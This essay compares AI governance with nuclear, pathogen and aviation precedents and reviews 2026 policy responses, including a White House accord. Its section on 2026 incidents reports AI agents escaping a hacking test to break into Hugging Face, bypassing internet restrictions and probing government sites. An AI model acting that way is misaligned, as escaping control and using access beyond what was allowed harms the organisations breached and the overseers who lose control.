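A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it without the owner losing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect these files from theft, but that can work only before release. A released model, like the published genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, cannot be recalled, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Running a very large model usually requires renting chips, so cloud companies could check their customers as DNA suppliers do. This would not help with models small enough to run on a home computer.

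**Agreement on the danger.** Vermeer says that biologists in the 1970s broadly agreed that gene splicing carried real risks, while AI researchers have no such consensus. He probably overstates the earlier agreement, since participants at Asilomar argued sharply. AI seems most like gain-of-function research, where experts also disagreed widely about the risk. Critics of the nuclear analogy add that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Röhrlich replies that the bombings did not simply persuade leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several of those involved thought the spread was inevitable, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create.

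Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear technology because inspectors can't weigh a model's ability to help a terrorist the way they can weigh plutonium. Baker thinks that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Inspecting chips might reveal a large secret training project, but it would reveal much less about what a permitted model could do. Mengesha cites evidence that even sophisticated capability tests miss risks that appear in real use.

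Klyman and Piliero argue that a clear line separates peaceful from military nuclear work and that AI has no such line. They put reprocessing on the military side, but civilian plants also reprocess reactor fuel. As Röhrlich points out, most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line. Governments negotiated the nuclear boundary and could negotiate one for AI, though it would need frequent revision.

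Reactors had partial failures before Three Mile Island, and AI systems have also failed without causing a catastrophe. Mengesha thinks it will be harder to learn from the AI failures. The IAEA has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand how serious an incident is. AI incidents don't fit into neat categories, and the dangers of AI may grow faster than institutions can learn. Mengesha therefore wants companies and governments to register in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A public authority could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before anyone had to use them.

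### The incidents of 2026

AI's clearest near miss so far came that summer. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

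Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. Anthropic separately disclosed that its models had reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data.

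Some important rules already existed:

| Measure | Date | Timing relative to Hugging Face's disclosure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | 11 months before | Binding |
| Illinois's AI audit law, signed | 6 July 2026 | 10 days before | Binding |
| OpenAI's training pause, announced | 18 August 2026 | 33 days after | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to admit embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | 58 days after | Voluntary |
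| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 75 days after | Voluntary |

The legally binding measures in the table came before the incidents were known. The responses to the incidents were fast but voluntary, partly because laws take a long time to pass. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came more than nine years after Castle Bravo, so a binding response to the AI incidents could still come. But the comparison contradicts the idea that governments never regulate AI until something goes wrong.

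At least one of the earlier measures was partly reactive. In June, a US government directive made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone for 18 days. At least one effort to relax the rules still went ahead after the July break-in. A European law that took effect on 27 July postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

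All the incidents that Biometric Update describes happened during testing, before customers had the systems, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a product would have come too late. To prevent this kind of accident, an AI rule would have to cover training and testing, much as reactor regulators license a plant before it starts running.

OpenAI's August measures covered some of that work. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But on 20 September, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier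 incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On either account, the first corrections had not solved the broader problem, much as NORAD's fix after its 1979 false alarm did not prevent another in 1980.

The pledge to embed evaluators could be more useful in the long run. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside experts work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November, leading developers had begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff, according to Regroup Playbook. Evaluators with that access can see dangerous work before release, but the company can ask them to leave unless a law prevents it.

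### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The one-page document asks each company to have internal controls, a safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee that checks whether the company fixes problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but IANS points out that it creates no enforceable duties.

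The accord was probably in part a response to the incidents. It came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and the controls agreed later address the same kind of failure. But it also suited the Trump administration's existing strategy of keeping America's lead in AI and managing the risks without slowing development. The incidents and the administration's preference for voluntary measures help explain why the companies and the White House acted that autumn, and why they signed an accord instead of supporting a law.

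On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process to keep its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls, and a committee of its board should aim to have reviewed its compliance.

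At the start of December, much of the accord was still a plan. It also lacks the pressure from insurers and a federal regulator that supported peer review in the American nuclear industry. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for a larger dialogue in May 2027.

### Choosing the lesson in advance

Historians worry that people pick a precedent because it supports what they already want. For example, according to Issues in Science and Technology, some people invoke the Manhattan Project to call for a huge national effort to build AI, while others invoke it to call for secrecy and control. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to claim leadership and draw attention away from nuclear weapons. Citing the agency only as a safety success therefore leaves out much of the reason it exists.

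Writers on AI governance have drawn opposite conclusions from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Klyman and Piliero suggest that it might be a feasible model for AI, while Wasil and colleagues treat the lack of inspectors as its main failing. They judge the treaty by different standards, since leaving out inspectors makes a treaty easier for states to agree on but also easier to break.

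Comparing AI only with nuclear weapons and pathogens can draw attention to the dangers of too much power and away from the harm done by technology that doesn't work reliably. Issues in Science and Technology also considers the polygraph, or lie detector, whose main problem was unreliability. American courts mostly kept it out of trials, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. The magazine describes a similar problem with facial recognition, which police have used to make wrongful arrests. An agency modelled on the IAEA would do little about such failures. Regroup Playbook prefers aviation as a model because its international rules have kept up with a fast-changing industry that the public uses every day. But airlines and governments both lose if planes crash, whereas a government might gain an advantage over its rivals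 by developing dangerous AI.

Hatz replies that policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, so scholars should examine it carefully instead of leaving it to others. She is right that ignoring the analogy won't stop people from using it. The best way to avoid being misled is to ask what made a precedent work and whether AI shares that feature. The IAEA can account for plutonium because nobody can copy it, so the agency's methods might work for scarce chips, but they are little help with a model that anyone can download.
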